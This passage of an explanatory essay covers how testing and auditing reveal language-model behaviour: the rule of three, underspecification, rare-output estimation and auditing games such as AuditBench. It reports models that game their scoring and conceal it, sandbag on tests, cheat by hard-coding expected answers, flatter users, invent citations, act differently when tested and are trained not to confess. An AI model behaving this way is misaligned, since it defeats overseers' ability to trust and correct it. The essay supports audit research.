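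Block considered typed conversations of up to an hour. There are finitely many, since a person can type only so much in that time. He imagined programmers listing every such conversation in which one participant's remarks are all sensible, and a machine that stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine gives a sensible answer to anything the person types, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

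Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He claimed that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them up, isn't intelligent. But he didn't require an intelligent system to work as people do, and thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because they processed information differently.

Nobody could build the table, because it would have to cover about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block reached this rough estimate by assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour. He replied that he was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This is a fair reply, but a counterexample that is only logically possible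 gives no reason to suspect that a real system that converses well uses such a table.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* also objects that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If so, Block's example doesn't establish that internal processes matter for intelligence. It still shows that a person can't tell from an hour's conversation alone whether the replies come from a table or from something that works them out. Moore's theorem explains why a longer test would only require a larger table.

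Less extreme cases occur in practice. Training has produced networks that do modular addition by different methods but give the same answer for every input. This doesn't contradict the recovery theorems, which require outputs for continuously varying inputs. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 takes only 12,769 different inputs, and many different networks can produce the full table of answers, which contains no slopes or kinks to examine.

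### A recovered network

Successful recovery gives an outsider much more than query access. The activations in the copy may have a different scale, but this doesn't affect many of the experiments researchers run inside networks. For example, the networks y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and y = 1.5 × ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂) compute the same function. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the ReLU's activation is 1 in the first network and 2 in the second, and the derivative of y with respect to that activation is 3 and 1.5. The product of activation and derivative is 3 in both networks. Copying the activation from a run on one input into a run on another also changes the output by the same amount in both.

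Further training can affect the two networks differently because their weight gradients differ. To predict how the original would respond to fine-tuning, a developer would therefore need to know the scale of its weights, which its outputs don't reveal.

A perfect copy of a network is as hard to understand as the original. Someone who recovered every weight of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, in the correct order and scale, would have the same numbers those researchers started with. They would still have to discover that the network adds by rotating around a circle.

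## What do tests of a large model say about inputs nobody tried?

Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer of commercial language models from their outputs. To learn how the rest of such a model behaves, outsiders have to run it on a sample of inputs and infer what it will do on others. If the model never fails on the sample, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how often it fails, but only for inputs from the same source.

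### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the mix that users will send. The probability that the model passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this probability is below 5%, the tester can reasonably rule it out. The highest failure rate left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Because the model is already fixed when the tests begin, it forms a hypothesis class with one member, and the bound for finite hypothesis classes gives the same result.

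After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 3 inputs in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that allows anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 prompts are really 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the tester has run only 100 tests and the limit is 3%. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the grader overlooks half the failures, the limit doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000.

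### When the inputs change

Like the bound for learning from random examples, this limit holds only for the mix of inputs used in the tests. If a model always fails on a type of prompt that makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs in that mix, 10,000 tests will include no prompts of that type about 90% of the time. If that type later makes up a tenth of what users send, the failure rate will be at least 10%, more than 300 times the limit.

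Running more tests from the same mix of inputs helps only if the mix includes the dangerous type. About 300,000 tests would have a 95% chance of including this type, but no number of tests from that mix would include a type that users have only just begun to send. A set of coding tasks wouldn't have revealed that models trained on insecure code also gave hostile answers to questions about AI and humanity. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that cause failures, however rare those inputs were in the tests.

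A model can behave differently on rare inputs that tests miss. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these differences would not show up in any feasible number of queries. Models also sometimes recognise tests, so their answers to testers may differ from their answers to users.

### Equal scores from different models

Test scores also don't show which of many possible models training has produced. Suppose two copies of a network learn to recognise a skin disease from photographs in which diseased skin is always both red and rough. One might rely on the redness and the other on the roughness. They would do equally well on new photographs from the same hospital, but only the second would still work with a camera that distorts colours.

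D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-back data from the same source. To detect this, they trained copies of a model that differed only in some arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, the number from which software generates the starting weights. They checked that the copies had similar test scores, then gave them stress tests of three kinds:

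- comparing accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types
- measuring accuracy on data that differ in a specific way, such as images with added noise or from another instrument
- changing one thing about an input and checking whether the output changes as it should.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports underspecification in every application it studied by training copies of a model and comparing them on stress tests. These applications included image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The copies didn't all get worse by the same amount on these tests, although nobody had intended them to differ.

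Underspecification is a separate problem from a misleading cue in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network that relied on surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions to diagnose them. The marks helped on held-back photographs, so any copy trained to do well on those would tend to use them. With underspecification, some copies may not have such a defect, and developers may be able to get a sound model without giving up accuracy on ordinary tests. But they can't assume that a retrained model will pass the stress tests its predecessor passed, even if both score the same on ordinary tests.

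*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring how far from unique a solution is by counting the different models one can train for the same task under certain constraints. Training a leading language model takes too much computation for its developer to train many whole models this way, so tests usually cover only one of the models that training could have produced.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

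The rule of three uses only whether the model passed each test. Someone with the weights can also measure how close it came to failing, and might use those measurements to estimate the probability of an output that never appeared in the tests.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as Spanish text and Python code, and asked how often the model would give a particular token the highest logit. They found the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They picked tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about 65,500 inputs to estimate those frequencies. With so few inputs, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

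Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token. They draw inputs from a new distribution in which the token is more common, then correct for the change. Suppose only one input produces the token, and its probability is one in a million in the original distribution and one in ten in the new one. Each appearance then counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. In 1,000 draws the input appears about 100 times, for a total of 0.001 occurrences, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability, one in a million.

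The gradient of the target token's logit guides the choice of inputs by giving a rough estimate of how much each possible token replacement would raise that logit. The simpler of two methods scores the tokens at each position separately. The other changes one token at a time and reruns the model to decide whether to keep each change, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The other splits each input's list of final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the token even if no real one did. The estimate would be unbiased if the two parts were independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still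 depend on each other.

The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into the factor by which a typical estimate was too high or too low:

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same estimate for every token, to represent ordinary sampling | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
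| Gradient search, each position separately | 4 | 7 |
| Gradient search, one change at a time | 6 | 5 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of 5 is still informative when the true values span a factor of 10,000. The search that treats positions separately did worse on deeper models, probably because linear approximations describe larger models less well. But a search can fail even when estimation is easy. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, yet anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

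The table also makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, partly because their main error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that someone testing a real model wouldn't know those probabilities. They found that the searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to overestimate.

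Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it breaks a probability of one in 100 million into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and generates variations on them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations could do better because it errs on the high side, so a tester worried about a catastrophe might prefer it despite its lower accuracy.

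All these experiments used small models, random text and single tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer who feared a particular token could filter it out, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied much larger models and more realistic behaviour. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one attempt may get a harmful answer on another. The researchers measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, even when it was tiny, and examined how the highest probability grew as they added prompts.

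Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the exponent. If every further tenfold increase halves it again, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. Jones and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

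Researchers tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

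Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63%. A developer who checked only for prompts that reliably cause harm would miss this risk.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed wording or keyword, which requires access to the model's output probabilities as well as its text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated the probabilities by sampling many answers to each prompt, and the forecasts remained accurate. Sampling takes much more computation but requires only the model's text.

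Like the rule of three, the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the source changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their method therefore helps predict what happens when a model is used more, but not when it is used in new ways.

### The case for fuller access

Casper and colleagues argue that query access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't guarantee that there are none. Understanding the computation inside a model could provide evidence that there is no failure. But they admit that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model that thoroughly.

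Their more immediate argument is that fuller access allows stronger searches. Gradients help auditors find harmful prompts that look like gibberish, which a person would be very unlikely to try. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can check whether it still has dangerous abilities that its developers trained it not to show. Information from outside the model can also help auditors decide what to test. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers in training were unrepresentative, auditors could look for that group's biases. To prevent leaks, companies could let auditors work on site, as nuclear facilities do with international inspectors.

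One of their examples concerns sycophancy. An auditor with query access can only look for cases in which a chat model panders to a user's politics. With access to the activations, the auditor could check whether the model represents those politics. If it doesn't, it can't adapt its answers to them. This would be strong evidence against sycophancy, but an auditor is unlikely to find it in a capable model, which can repeat a user's stated politics on request and so must represent them somewhere. The auditor would then have to find out whether the model uses that information when it shouldn't.

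*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. Queries show how the system would actually behave, and auditors don't need a theory of its internals to use them. This is true for the inputs auditors try, and the disagreement is mainly about whether it extends to inputs they haven't tried.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that looks for bias by changing a model's internal activations. The method often found substantial bias where tests that changed the inputs found little. The researchers then confirmed the risk by changing the inputs in a different way, which showed that the bias was visible in the model's outputs but the first set of queries had missed it.

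### Auditing games

A fair comparison between levels of access requires models with known flaws. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues used a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much any kind of access helps. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, query access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

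*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) argues that a model has to represent a secret internally to use it, so we might expect access to the model's internals to help uncover the secret. In one of the paper's examples, a model refuses to state the user's gender while its activations contain strong signals for "female". The researchers say they picked their examples for clarity, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

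AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to disclose it. The combinations produced 56 models.

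The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had another model generate many varied prompts:

- Text completion, which gives the model plain text to continue instead of a chat, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
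- Asking the model to write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, which forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words, raised it to 51.6%.

These tools don't need access to the activations or weights, but they require more control than an ordinary chat window offers. Without the generated prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Tools that used the activations were less successful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and lowered the rate by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Steering models towards honesty was especially unhelpful, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the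 investigator false leads.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the models had to write the user's next message, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on those with weaker training against confessing.

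AuditBench is good evidence that questioning a model can work as well as looking inside it, or better. It doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because none of its tools used gradients to search for harmful prompts or fine-tuned the model further. It also left out newer methods such as attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens. Internal access did have an advantage in work by Julian Minder and others, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite. There, an AI investigator also had the model from before fine-tuning. It compared activations from the two versions and identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than investigators who relied on prompts.

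The results also depend on how the investigator used its evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tool. The planted behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find, since they came from narrow fine-tuning.

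Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds modulo 113, argued in 2025 that neither questioning models nor looking inside them is sufficient alone. One AuditBench case combined the two methods. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. In tests on one of these models, the investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Using prefilling with generated prompts, the investigator identified it in 15 of 16.
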